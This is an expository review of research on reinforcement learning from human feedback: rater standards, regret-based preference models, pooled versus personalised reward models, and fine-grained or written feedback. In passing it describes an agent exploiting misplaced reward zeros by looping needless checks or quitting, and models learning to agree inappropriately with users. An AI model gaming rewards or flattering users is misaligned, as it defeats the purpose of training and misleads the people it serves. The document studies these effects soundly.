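When a rater compares two responses to the same prompt, the usual standard V(x) cancels out, as does the rater's generosity. A rater who has grown used to excellent answers may find both responses disappointing and still prefer the same one as before.

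The cancellation depends on the two responses starting from the same place. In the Atari experiments, the two clips generally started from different places. One might begin with the player in trouble and the other with the player far ahead. Christiano and colleagues noted that this makes people's choices harder to interpret. A contractor could reasonably prefer a skilful escape from a bad position to a careless move in a good one, or the reverse.

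Ratings of single answers are more vulnerable to shifting standards than comparisons are. Policy-dependent feedback would produce the kind of drift seen in Ziegler and colleagues' marks out of ten. Thumbs-up ratings like those behind the GPT-4o update could drift in the same way. If users approve of a certain kind of answer 80% of the time in January but 60% in June because they have come to expect more, a reward model trained on both months would learn that the older model's style is better.

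Raters' comparisons could also change if the model's progress altered what they care about. A rater may choose the more fluent answer while the model still writes garbled sentences, then the more accurate one once every answer is fluent. In the standard account of RLHF, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe it, each pair has a fixed probability that one response will win, so such a change would count as noise. No published study seems to have measured whether this happens. A direct test modelled on the dog experiment would give one group of raters an hour of weak answers and another an hour of strong ones, then ask both to judge the same pairs.

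### What people compare when an agent takes several steps

RLHF researchers had usually assumed that people prefer whichever clip contains more reward, which is known as the partial-return model. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) challenge this assumption with the example of a car near a brick wall. In one clip, the car speeds towards the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the scrape lowers the reward within a clip, so the partial-return model predicts that people will prefer the first clip, even though the car is about to crash.

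Their alternative is the regret model, which measures how far behaviour falls short of the best possible. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

regret = V*(start) − [reward during the clip + V*(end)]

V* is the value of a state assuming perfect play from that point on. Suppose a task costs 1 point per step and a clip starts five steps from the goal, so V*(start) is −5. An agent that takes two steps towards the goal loses 2 points and ends in a state worth −3, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. An agent that takes two steps away ends in a state worth −7, so its regret is 4. Both agents lose 2 points, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose each clip equally often, while the regret model predicts that they will usually choose the agent that got closer.

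To compare the models, Knox and colleagues taught 50 people the rules of a delivery game, let them play it, and asked them to choose between pairs of clips. The regret model predicted their 1,812 choices better, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses are equivalent to assigning people's actual choices probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50%, so both models left most of the variation unexplained. Reward functions learned with the regret model also produced better play.

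The regret model resembles the account behind COACH, but it uses a fixed standard. COACH assumes that people compare an action with the learner's current behaviour, whereas the regret model assumes that they compare it with the best possible behaviour, which is the same however skilled the learner is. Evidence that people judge by regret therefore doesn't show that they adjust to the model they are judging.

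### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that if people choose by regret, a model fitted to their choices approximates the optimal advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), rather than the reward. RLHF engineers then give the model's scores to a reinforcement learning algorithm as if they were rewards.

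This mistake does little harm for a chatbot, because the usual pipeline treats a whole response as one action. V*(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so the response with the highest advantage also has the highest value. This remains true with the penalty for drifting from the starting model, since subtracting V*(x) from every response's score doesn't change how the responses compare, and engineers would run the same code under either interpretation.

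The advantage interpretation also explains why a model can be trained on the score for a single turn. If the score is a reward, training on it alone ignores everything that happens later in the conversation, a choice that the 2023 paper calls unexplained. An advantage already includes later consequences. For example, a rater who prefers a clarifying question to a hasty answer is considering what the question will lead to in the next turn. Knox and Stone had made the same argument for TAMER.

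The mistake can matter when an agent takes many steps and training adds up their scores. Under the true optimal advantage function, the best available action scores 0 and every other action scores less. But comparisons between clips of equal length cannot determine where zero lies, because adding the same constant to every step's score does not change the predicted preferences.

An agent might be able to repeat a check needlessly, with a true advantage of −0.05. If every learned score is 0.1 too high, each repeat adds 0.05 to the agent's total, so it gains by checking forever. If every score is 0.1 too low, ten useful steps with a true advantage of 0 each score −1 in total. Giving up at once has a true advantage of −0.5 and scores −0.6, so the agent gives up. An agent that took the highest-scoring action at each step would make neither error.

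Knox and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,080 runs on small grid-based tasks. Whether the agent added up the scores or just took the best one changed its performance in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the loops available to the agent correctly predicted which method would do better. Including clips that continue past the end of the task, where every further step is worth 0, partly fixed the problem by moving the learned scores closer to the right zero. They simulated the preferences, so the runs show what would follow if people judged by regret. They did not test language-model agents.

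Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, object that the optimal advantage ignores which policy produced the behaviour. They argue for a measure that combines how well the learner is actually likely to do with how well a perfect one would do.

| Account | Formula | What scores zero |
|---|---|---|
| COACH | Q(s, a) − V(s) | Doing as well as the learner usually does |
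| Regret model, 2022 | Q*(s, a) − V*(s) | Taking the best action |
| Policy-labelled version, 2025 | Q(s, a) − V*(s) | Taking the best action and then continuing perfectly |

The difference matters when a dataset mixes clips from several agents. A weak agent might do better from one situation and a strong agent from another. If the dataset doesn't record which agent produced each clip, the preferences appear to contradict each other, and the algorithm treats the contradiction as random noise. Cho and colleagues therefore label each clip with the policy that produced it, which improved results on simulated robot tasks. A company training a language-model agent over several rounds could easily keep this record, since it knows which version it was running.

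Knox's 2023 paper calls for research on influencing people to fit a chosen model of preference, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) takes up that approach. The 2025 paper also explains that the partial-return model survives because it is simpler to learn with and much research already builds on it.

### Was policy-dependent feedback ignored?

Ho and colleagues reported in 2015 that people praise a learner less as it improves. The clearest demonstration that feedback depends on the learner's current behaviour appeared in January 2017, too late to count as an earlier finding. Christiano's team cited the 2017 paper but did not discuss its finding about people. Later pipelines inherited the team's Bradley-Terry formula, which has no term for the model's current behaviour.

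On present evidence, the older finding that people judge against the model's current behaviour does not seem to carry over to comparisons. Two responses to one prompt share the same baseline, and nobody has shown that raters' choices between them shift as a model improves. RLHF's builders chose comparisons for their consistency, so avoiding this problem was partly luck. Collecting fresh comparisons doesn't show that they had learned from the older finding either, since the experiment that justified this practice involved no human judges.

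In 2019 Ziegler's team found that ratings of single answers drifted, but did not connect this to earlier work. The problem could return wherever a company trains on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The first RLHF pipelines could not have ignored the regret model, because it came later. It was also hardly a rediscovery by outsiders, since Knox and Stone, who built TAMER, helped develop it. The risk of misplaced zeros that it revealed will matter most if companies train agents on people's comparisons of long sequences of actions.

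## Whose preferences does a pooled reward model learn?

Even if every rater kept the same standard throughout a project, two raters could still want different things. Cobot's designers faced this problem in LambdaMOO's Living Room, where between five and twenty people were usually present and anyone could reward or punish the agent. Most of Cobot's 254 teachers gave little feedback, but 15 gave it 50 times or more, and User M, who liked roll calls, gave nearly a fifth of all feedback.

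Isbell and colleagues learned a separate value function for each user to estimate how much reward each action would bring from that user in a given situation. Cobot then acted on a mixture of the policies it had learned for the people in the room.

Cobot's designers had two other reasons for learning a separate function for each user, besides stopping enthusiasts from deciding how Cobot behaved for everyone. Users plainly had different tastes, and making the system discover that identity mattered would have wasted scarce feedback. A single function would also have had to account for which of about 250 people were present. The number of possible combinations doubles with each person, so learning would have been too slow to keep users interested.

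Some of the separate functions captured how a user's preferences changed with the situation, as well as the user's favourite action. User O seemed to dislike roll calls mainly when Cobot kept repeating them. User P followed Cobot to its home, where it was usually alone, and seemed to want different behaviour there.

### What a pooled model records

RLHF pipelines usually fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer response a and 40% always prefer response b. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives

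r(a) − r(b) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

This is the score difference the model would learn if every rater mildly preferred a and picked b two times in five, but no rater in the example has that preference.

Training can amplify this small score difference, like any other, until the model almost always gives the higher-scoring response. After ideal training with a drift penalty of 0.05, a model that initially gave each response half the time would give b about three times in 10,000. Even with a penalty ten times as large, it would give b only 31% of the time.

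Pooled comparisons also lose the strength of each person's preference. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant makes an answer 1 point less useful to each wealthy student and 20 points more useful to each poorer one. If 80% of students are wealthy, mentioning it raises average usefulness by 3.2 points. But students prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores the less useful answer 1.39 higher. They prove that no method can always recover the average from such comparisons alone, however many there are.

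They also prove that a pooled Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the others. With a third response, c, added to the earlier example, the 60% group ranks the responses a, b, c, and the 40% group ranks them b, c, a.

| Response | Preferred to a | Preferred to b | Preferred to c | Average |
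|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| b | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| c | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Now b gets the highest score, although 60% of raters still prefer a to b. The larger group could make a win by falsely claiming to prefer c to b, which would lower b's average to 40%. Contractors whose employers check whether they agree with researchers have little reason to try this, but users with strong opinions might.

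The proof assumes that raters compare every pair equally often and that the model can give each response any score, so real reward models follow the rule only approximately. Pooling does not distort the ranking if disagreement is random, meaning that raters' departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. If disagreement has a pattern, pooling can distort the ranking.

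### How far did the raters agree?

The pipeline teams' published agreement rates cannot settle this. The table gives figures from Ziegler et al., Stiennon et al., Ouyang et al. and Bai et al., in that order.

| Project | Raters | Agreement | Rate expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | Freelancers hired through Scale AI | 38% to 46%, rater with researcher | 25% |
| OpenAI, 2020 (summaries) | Contractors paid by the hour | 72%, rater with rater | 50% |
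| OpenAI, 2022 (InstructGPT) | About 40 contractors | 73%, rater with rater | 50% |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Crowdworkers, roughly 20 of whom supplied about 80% of the data | 63%, rater with researcher | 50% |

If all pairs were alike, 73% agreement could mean that everyone shares one preference but misjudges about 16% of the time. It could equally mean that 84% of people firmly prefer one response and 16% the other. Researchers can distinguish the two by having the same people judge the same pairs again, but most pipelines collected only one person's judgment of each pair. Ouyang and colleagues write that, to save money, they had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each.

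Some disagreement between raters clearly isn't a lasting difference in taste. Stiennon's team found that two researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion may have exposed mistakes, or one researcher may have persuaded the other. Raters can also interpret the question differently. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately.

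People contributed unevenly to Anthropic's data, as they did to Cobot's, but Isbell's team limited the influence of heavy contributors and Bai's team did not. Bai's team identified the most prolific crowdworkers, checked how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and kept working with those who did well. It gave every comparison equal weight, so someone who judged ten times as many pairs had ten times the influence. Bai and colleagues hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking, but 20 people made four-fifths of the comparisons, so the crowd was effectively smaller than the number of contributors suggests.

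### Signs of a pattern in the disagreement

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. After setting aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, the team found that raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The public version of the second dataset omitted the pairs with high disagreement, so the team obtained the individual judgments from its creators.

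The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories, several of which could apply to one pair. Length played a part in 38% of disputes in one dataset and 44% in the other. Formatting, ambiguous prompts and taste in creative writing were also common causes, while errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24% of disputes, respectively. So although other researchers found that people prefer longer answers on average, people may be split between those who want detail and those who want a quick reply.

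Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes. Their categories make this plausible, but they inferred the causes from the text without asking the raters or retesting them. Raters who waver over how long an answer should be could produce the same disagreement as raters with stable but different preferences.

The evidence about reward models is firmer. Standard models favoured one response about as strongly on disputed pairs as on pairs where raters agreed, even when trained on every individual judgment instead of the majority's choice. Zhang and colleagues then trained a model to predict a mean and a spread for each response's score. It predicted choices as well as a standard model did. Given one disputed and one undisputed pair from the first dataset, it identified the disputed one about 62% of the time, while the comparable standard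 models did slightly worse than chance.

Siththaranjan's team had tested a similar idea on Bai's data, in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others judged harmfulness. They trained the reward model without labels showing which question each rater had answered. In one version of their model, the text of a response explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined. The lower combined figure showed that the ratings conflicted, even though the model had no information about the source of the conflict.

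When the researchers gave an ordinary pooled model pairs of responses to prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safeguards, it chose the unsafe response 25% of the time. Another version of their model, which judged each response by the low end of its predicted scores, chose it 13% of the time and was only slightly worse at judging helpfulness.

Differences between groups of people are harder to establish. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies. The models' rankings depended on who rated them. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than it did overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. But different random samples of 100 people also produced noticeably different rankings, so chance may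 explain part of the regional variation.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. The US population as a whole fared slightly better when 100 white Americans chose than when a representative 100 did, but non-white participants fared worse, so an average can hide a loss to a minority. When the most popular model among US participants appeared, it was their first choice 45% of the time, which is well above the 25% expected by chance among four replies but still less than half. The study encouraged people to discuss their values and controversial subjects, so it probably found more disagreement than ordinary requests would produce.

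### Reward models for individuals and groups

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) divides the alternatives to a single pooled score into methods that use rater information to learn personal or group rewards and methods that predict a range of scores. The paper supplements comparisons with coarse quality labels, because comparisons alone do not determine both the average score and its spread.

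The closest relative of Cobot is *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026). Its method learns a small set of K reward functions that all raters share, and describes each rater n by a set of weights:

rₙ = wₙ₁V₁ + wₙ₂V₂ + … + wₙₖVₖ

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. If one function rewarded brevity and another rewarded detail, a rater who likes short answers might have a weight of 0.9 on the first and 0.1 on the second. These personal models can then become members of a simulated jury.

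For most users, Cobot's learned policy stayed close to choosing all nine actions equally often, partly because they had given too little feedback to reveal a strong preference. Shared functions help with this problem because the system needs to learn only a few weights for each person and can learn the functions themselves from everyone's data. But the raters' weights have to differ. Otherwise, their choices would reveal only one combination of the functions and not the individual functions. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) studies how much diversity among raters is enough.

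*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes other methods, including some that prioritize the worst-served group during training and others that select which people to ask for feedback. Much of the evidence for personalized methods comes from artificial tests. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier studies simulated disagreements using features the researchers had picked. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), leading reward models struggled to judge answers by an individual's preferences. Most RLHF methods still pool preferences, assuming a single reward function and treating disagreement as noise, according to *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026).

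### Why a company might still pool

Cobot's teachers were also its users, so a reward function learned from User M could serve User M. A contractor who judges chatbot answers is usually not the customer who will read them. Knowing the contractor's taste helps a customer only if the company can tell that their tastes are similar, and a new customer may have given no feedback to judge by.

InstructGPT's reward models also predicted the choices of raters outside their training data almost as well as those of the raters they were trained on. This supports pooling preferences within a small, screened team, but not across the wider public. Even within the team, the result may not rule out a consistent split in preferences. If each of the five groups of raters in that test had been split 60/40 in the same way, a model that always predicted the majority's choice would have done equally well on both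 sets of raters.

A company may also want one policy for everyone, especially for dangerous requests. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous, even though ignoring how strongly people feel fails the students who need a grant. Kirk and colleagues add that people may want things that harm them or others, such as a chatbot that takes their side in a political debate.

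Pooling offers some protection here. If half the raters reward answers that favour one party and half reward those that favour the other, the two biases cancel, whereas a personal model would learn each rater's bias and reproduce it. Giving models a matching user profile has already made them agree inappropriately more often. But pooling does not remove a preference that raters share, such as liking to be agreed with.

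### Did RLHF ignore the conflict between teachers?

Ouyang and colleagues recognized the problem with pooling in 2022 but set it aside. They wrote that a single model is unlikely to suit all raters when they disagree, and that the average preference may be the wrong target. They suggested that when a text mainly affects a minority group, the judgments of raters from that group might deserve more weight. They also proposed models that follow the preferences of particular groups, but left them for later and warned that somebody would have to decide which groups to represent.

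A year later, *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) listed the idea that one model can represent many users among the field's "presumptions", meaning its implicit premises. That describes common practice well but is too harsh on the InstructGPT team, which had stated the premise and questioned it.

The concern about heavy contributors raised in the Cobot work got less attention. Bai's team reported the imbalance in its data without discussing whose tastes it favoured, and nobody appears to have published a test of whether those 20 or so people skewed the reward model. Anthropic could check by retraining the model with equal weight for each rater.

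Cobot's remedy, a separate function for each person, looks more like a finding that was later rediscovered. Neither Siththaranjan's team nor Zhang's cites Isbell in its work on disagreement. Peter Stone co-wrote the Cobot paper and presented TAMER with Knox eight years later. Christiano's team cited TAMER rather than the Cobot paper, and each TAMER agent had only one teacher, which may be why the idea was overlooked.

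## Does feedback richer than a comparison train better models?

Even a separate reward function for each rater would be trained only on which responses that rater chose. Researchers in interactive machine learning found that people teaching a system usually want to tell it more than that, and will try to do so through whatever kind of feedback the system accepts.

In Sophie's Kitchen, 15 of the 18 participants used rewards to tell the robot what to do next, although Thomaz and colleagues had ruled this out. In the clearest cases, participants clicked on an empty bowl or tray on the shelf while Sophie faced the shelf, and sent a positive message. Leaving a bowl empty on the shelf is not a step in baking a cake, so the researchers concluded that the message was guidance about what to pick up next. In interviews, many participants said they had sent messages about an object when they wanted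 Sophie to use it. For eight participants, fewer than half of these object messages concerned the object she had used last.

The learning algorithm could not interpret such a message. It applied all praise to past actions, so a teacher who praised the bowl to make Sophie pick it up was rewarding her for whatever she had just done.

Thomaz and Breazeal later changed the interface and the algorithm to accept guidance, and Amershi and colleagues report that Sophie's learning improved significantly. One reason is that a teacher who points to the right object can save Sophie most of the attempts she would otherwise need to find the right action. She had two to seven actions available in each state. If five are available and one is right, trying them in random order without repeating any takes three attempts on average, and a reward can confirm the right action only after she has tried it.

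### What teachers say when nothing restricts them

Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning* (2007), placed no restrictions on feedback. They gave 13 students with no background in computer science printed emails from the energy company Enron. Software had sorted the emails into four folders, and each printout explained the software's choice by showing a rule, a list of keywords or a similar email. The students could correct the folder, write on the paper, move the printouts around and say whatever they thought would improve the system.

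Amershi and colleagues describe the result as about 500 instances of feedback, a figure that covers all the remarks Stumpf's team classified, including praise and expressions of confusion. The team counted 331 suggestions for change. Of these, 53% proposed that the software use different words to classify messages, and 12% proposed giving a word more or less weight. Others required information the software didn't have. For example, one student wanted a message filed as company news because it came from the chairman, and pointed out that "resume" does not always refer to a job application.

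Stumpf and colleagues estimated that existing algorithms could use 27% of the suggestions fairly directly, and another 24% if the system also had some common-sense knowledge about which words belong to which topics. The rest needed new research.

*Human Natural Instruction of a Simulated Electronic Student* (Kaochar, Peralta and colleagues, 2011) studied how people choose between kinds of teaching. Twelve people taught a simulated drone to find cargo boats, measure their radiation and file a report. A hidden person controlled the drone, so the limits of a real learning algorithm could not discourage the teachers. They could demonstrate a procedure, label examples of a concept, or give feedback as one to three happy or frowning faces.

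Teachers used feedback less than demonstrations or examples, and they gave most of it late. They gave 7.5% of it in the first part of the session, 30% in the second and 62.5% in the last, while they spread demonstrations and examples almost evenly. Kaochar and colleagues concluded that feedback was most useful for refining behaviour that the learner had acquired in other ways. In a larger study with 44 participants, *Towards Understanding How Humans Teach Robots* (2011), the team found that teaching styles varied considerably. According to Amershi and colleagues, none of Kaochar's users taught by feedback alone.

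In an earlier pilot, teachers typed free-form feedback to a learner in a simulated world of blocks. Some of it was just "good" or "no", but some included a correction, such as "No, the blocks need to be on the ground, not the top".

The usual RLHF pipeline follows an order similar to the one Kaochar's teachers chose. Stiennon's team, for example, first trained its model to imitate human-written summaries and then used comparisons to refine it. RLHF therefore includes demonstration. But a rater who notices a false sentence in the better of two responses cannot switch to another way of teaching, and the rater's click records nothing about the mistake.

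### How little a comparison carries

A choice between two responses has only two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information, however long the responses are. It carries a full bit only if both outcomes were equally likely beforehand.

A ranking carries more information than a single comparison, but less than the number of comparisons it produces suggests. InstructGPT's raters could rank nine responses at once, which gave 36 comparisons. There are 362,880 ways to order nine responses, so a ranking without ties carries at most log₂(362,880), or about 18.5 bits. That is at most about half a bit per comparison, because many of the 36 results follow from the others.

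Mistakes reduce the amount further. If a rater picks the wrong response with probability e, a comparison carries at most

1 + e · log₂(e) + (1 − e) · log₂(1 − e)

bits about which response is really better. If every disagreement among InstructGPT's raters was a mistake, e was about 0.16, and each comparison carried about 0.37 bits.

A comparison also doesn't show which part of a response is at fault. If a response of 15 sentences loses because one is false, the reward model learns to give the whole response a lower score. When the policy later writes something similar, the usual pipeline gives it one score after the last word, and training makes the 14 true sentences less likely along with the false one. Thousands of comparisons can correct this error, because true sentences also appear in responses that win. Supporters of comparisons can therefore reply that raters make them quickly, and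 that a large number will eventually provide the information missing from a single one.

### Marking the errors in an answer

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, tested whether it helps to score the parts of a text separately. Their first experiment used no new human judgments. They trained GPT-2 to continue web text without becoming offensive, with an existing toxicity detector as the judge. One version of the model received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 − T(n), where T(n) is the detector's toxicity score for all n sentences. The other received a reward after each sentence j, equal to the change that the sentence made:

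T(j − 1) − T(j)

These rewards sum to T(0) − T(n), which differs from the single reward only by a constant. The two versions therefore had the same objective and differed only in when the reward arrived.

The timing of the rewards mattered. Before training, GPT-2 had an average toxicity of 0.192, measured on the most toxic of four continuations of each prompt. Training with the single reward lowered this to 0.130. Training with the sentence rewards lowered it to 0.081, took fewer steps and produced more fluent text. The continuations were at most 48 tokens long, and a single score should be harder to learn from in a longer text because it covers more sentences.

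The second experiment used human raters. A small language model, T5-large, answered factual questions with the help of passages from an encyclopedia. Raters marked three kinds of error, each at a different scale:

- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, for each part of a sentence
- false or unverifiable claims, for each sentence
- missing information, for the answer as a whole

Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each kind. The relevance model, for example, gives +1 to a part of a sentence that it considers free of error and −1 to one that it does not. The total reward at each token t is

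r(t) = Σ wₖ · Rₖ(t) − penalty for drifting from the starting model

where Rₖ(t) is the score from reward model k if a segment that it judges ends at t, and 0 otherwise. The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. A relevant but false sentence therefore earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and a relevant, true one earns 0.8, even if both are in the same answer.

For the baseline, the same group of raters compared four answers to each question in pairs, and the researchers trained an ordinary reward model on their choices. The table gives results on the test questions. The first two columns show the share of text that the model judged free of errors, and the third shows a score with no fixed scale.

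| Training | Relevant parts of sentences | Factual sentences | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 |
| With comparisons | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 |
| With marked errors | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |

These scores come from the same three reward models used to train the model in the last row, which gives that model an advantage. But human judges who rated 200 answers found a similar pattern. They rated answers from the model trained on marked errors as more complete than the comparison-trained model's on 19.5% of questions and less complete on 9.5%, with ties on the rest. The comparison-trained model also produced more irrelevant or repetitive text than the model it started from.

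The gain was smaller when judges considered the answers as a whole. They preferred the model trained on marked errors for 61 questions and the comparison-trained model for 49, and called the other 90 ties. If the models were equally good, a gap of 12 or more would still occur by chance about 30% of the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training on marked errors reduces the errors raters mark, but weak evidence that people prefer the resulting answers.

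This is nevertheless one of the few tests that gave both methods equal rater time. Marking the errors in one answer took about six minutes, and so did comparing four answers. Each method used about 2,800 questions, or roughly 280 hours of work. Four answers can be ranked in 75 possible orders, counting ties, so a ranking provides at most 6.2 bits of information. Marking an answer of four sentences with two parts each involves 12 yes-or-no judgments about relevance and facts, which provide at most 12 bits. The true gap may be narrower because raters can leave most sentences in a good answer unmarked.

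Raters also agreed more on each kind of error than on which answer was better. Wu and colleagues attributed this to more concrete definitions. The crowdworkers for *Safe RLHF* likewise agreed more on helpfulness and safety separately than on one overall preference. Wu and colleagues' reward model trained on overall comparisons predicted only 57.2% of choices, while their completeness model predicted 70.9% of its own pairs. The two sets of pairs were not equally hard, but 57.2% is not far above guessing, which suggests that the model learned little from the comparisons.

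### Training on written criticism

Stumpf's students wrote their suggestions in ordinary English, which the email software of 2007 could not follow but a large language model can. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) used this ability to train a model on written criticism of its summaries of Reddit posts. Stiennon's team had used the same summarization task.

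1. A model summarises a post, and a rater writes down the summary's most important shortcoming. The comments averaged about 20 tokens, and 77% of them concerned information that the summary had missed or covered badly.
2. The model reads the post, the summary and the comment, and writes five new versions.
3. The model estimates how well each version follows the comment, and the researchers keep the best one.
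4. The researchers train GPT-3 to produce the chosen versions directly from the posts.

The same raters also compared pairs of summaries and wrote an ideal summary of each post, so Scheurer and colleagues could compare several ways of using 5,000 posts. The table shows how often judges preferred each method's summaries to human-written ones, with ties counted as half.

| Method | Preferred to the human summary |
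|---|---|
| The model that wrote the first summaries, with no further training | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 trained on those first summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 trained on the human summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 trained on versions that followed written comments | 31.3% |
| The same, with a comparison-trained reward model choosing the best of 64 outputs | 50.8% |

The third and fourth rows are too close to tell apart, since each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points. But training on the written comments clearly did better than no training. The combination in the last row, which was judged in a separate round, roughly matched the human writers.

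Comparisons also did well on their own. When Scheurer and colleagues had the comparison-trained reward model choose the best of 64 summaries from the untrained model in the first row, the chosen summaries beat those from all of the first four methods. A team could therefore get better summaries from comparisons than from written criticism alone, if it accepted the extra computing each time someone used the model. This doesn't settle which kind of feedback is more informative, because the reward model had 64 attempts to choose from and the other methods had one.

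Much of the improvement came from having the model rewrite its summaries, even without a human comment. Judges preferred the new version to the first 59.4% of the time without a comment, 63.9% with one, and 69.1% with the best of five versions. The comments had a clearer effect on the rater's main complaint, which the new version fixed 30.8% of the time without the comment and 49.6% with it.

The preference for longer text that other researchers found in comparisons also reappeared. The researchers tried several ways to choose among the five versions and checked them against human rankings. Asking the model which version best followed the comment beat a random choice 56% of the time, while taking the longest version beat it 65% of the time. Most comments asked for better coverage, so longer versions may have been better, but the judges may also have favored length itself.

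### What richer feedback costs

The two studies give different answers on cost. The table lists the average time a rater needed for each task.

| Study | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Scheurer and colleagues | Compare two summaries | 1 minute |
| | Write a comment on one summary | 3 minutes |
| | Write an ideal summary | 3¼ minutes |
| Wu and colleagues | Compare four long answers | 6 minutes |
| | Mark the errors in one long answer | 6 minutes |
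| | Write an answer | 15 minutes |

For short summaries, a team can collect three comparisons in the time it takes to get one comment. At these rates, 5,000 comparisons take about 85 hours and 5,000 comments about 250. For long answers, Wu's raters had to check claims against several passages whichever task they were doing, so marking errors took no longer than comparing. The extra time needed for richer feedback therefore seems to depend on how much reading the judgment requires. Chatbots' long answers to difficult questions are closer to Wu's case than to Scheurer's short summaries.

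Richer feedback is also harder to check than comparisons, for which a company can measure how often two raters choose the same response. Wu and colleagues found that two raters seldom marked exactly the same words but agreed reasonably well on which sentences contained an error, so the team recorded errors by sentence or part of a sentence. Written comments had no equally simple measure, and Scheurer and colleagues reviewed comments by hand when they selected their 31 raters. The quality of the comments probably mattered, because in the team's earlier work a model trained on 100 comments written by the researchers themselves beat the untrained model, whereas a model later trained on 100 comments from hired raters did worse than the untrained one.

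Finally, someone has to decide how the learning algorithm should use each signal, and a wrong decision can make richer feedback worse than none. Interactive machine learning had already produced evidence of this. In *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009) gave a learning algorithm the suggestions made by the 13 students in their study. In one version, if a student had said that a word mattered, the algorithm had to give that word extra weight for the folder. This version sorted new emails less accurately than one that learned only from the students' corrected folders. Accuracy was 5% lower when the students had seen keyword explanations and about 3% lower when they had seen similar emails.

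Stumpf and colleagues found several reasons. Students tended to name obvious words, such as "enron" for the company news folder, which the software had already learned. They also named too few words to change many decisions, and some of the new rules forced the algorithm into settings that fitted the data badly.

In a second version, the team treated each student as another classifier. The student's chosen words counted as votes for where an unsorted email belonged, and the algorithm learned from the emails it could place with most confidence. With suggestions from keyword explanations, this beat learning from corrected folders alone for 11 of 13 students. With suggestions from similar emails, it did so for only 7 of 12, which could easily be chance. The gains were largest for students whose corrected folders had helped the software least. The test was small, with at most 11 commented emails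 per student, but both versions learned from the same suggestions, so the opposite results came from how the algorithm used them.

Wu's three reward models need similar care because they conflict. When the researchers removed the relevance model, the average answer length grew from 102 to 179, as the policy copied large parts of the passages to score well on completeness. When they removed the factual model, the policy answered briefly without using the passages and made up more. With a single reward model, raters make these trade-offs each time they choose, but using three moves these decisions about what people want to the engineer who sets the weights. This can still be useful, since raising or lowering the weight on relevance produced shorter or longer answers without new feedback.

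Written criteria, or rubrics, also record what makes an answer good, and an AI judge can apply them to new answers. Rubrics and comparisons can be used together. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, as its title indicates, derives its criteria for each request from human preferences. Scheurer's best result also came from adding a second kind of feedback to comparisons. A fairer test of each kind of feedback would start from the same model, give each group of raters the same number of hours, and allow every trained model the same number of attempts.

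### Did RLHF's builders miss a better way to learn?

Sophie's teachers, Stumpf's students and Kaochar's drone trainers had all shown by 2011 that people want to give more than a score. The main RLHF pipelines kept demonstrations but reduced feedback to a choice between responses. After 2020, both Wu's and Scheurer's teams reported that such choices convey too little. Neither team cites Thomaz, Stumpf or Kaochar, so judged by citations, this is a rediscovery. The nearest link is that Scheurer's team cites a paper on learning rewards from language co-written by Ho, who studied how people train virtual dogs. Wu's team drew instead on research into evaluating machine-written text, which had found that people struggle to compare long outputs with several kinds of error.

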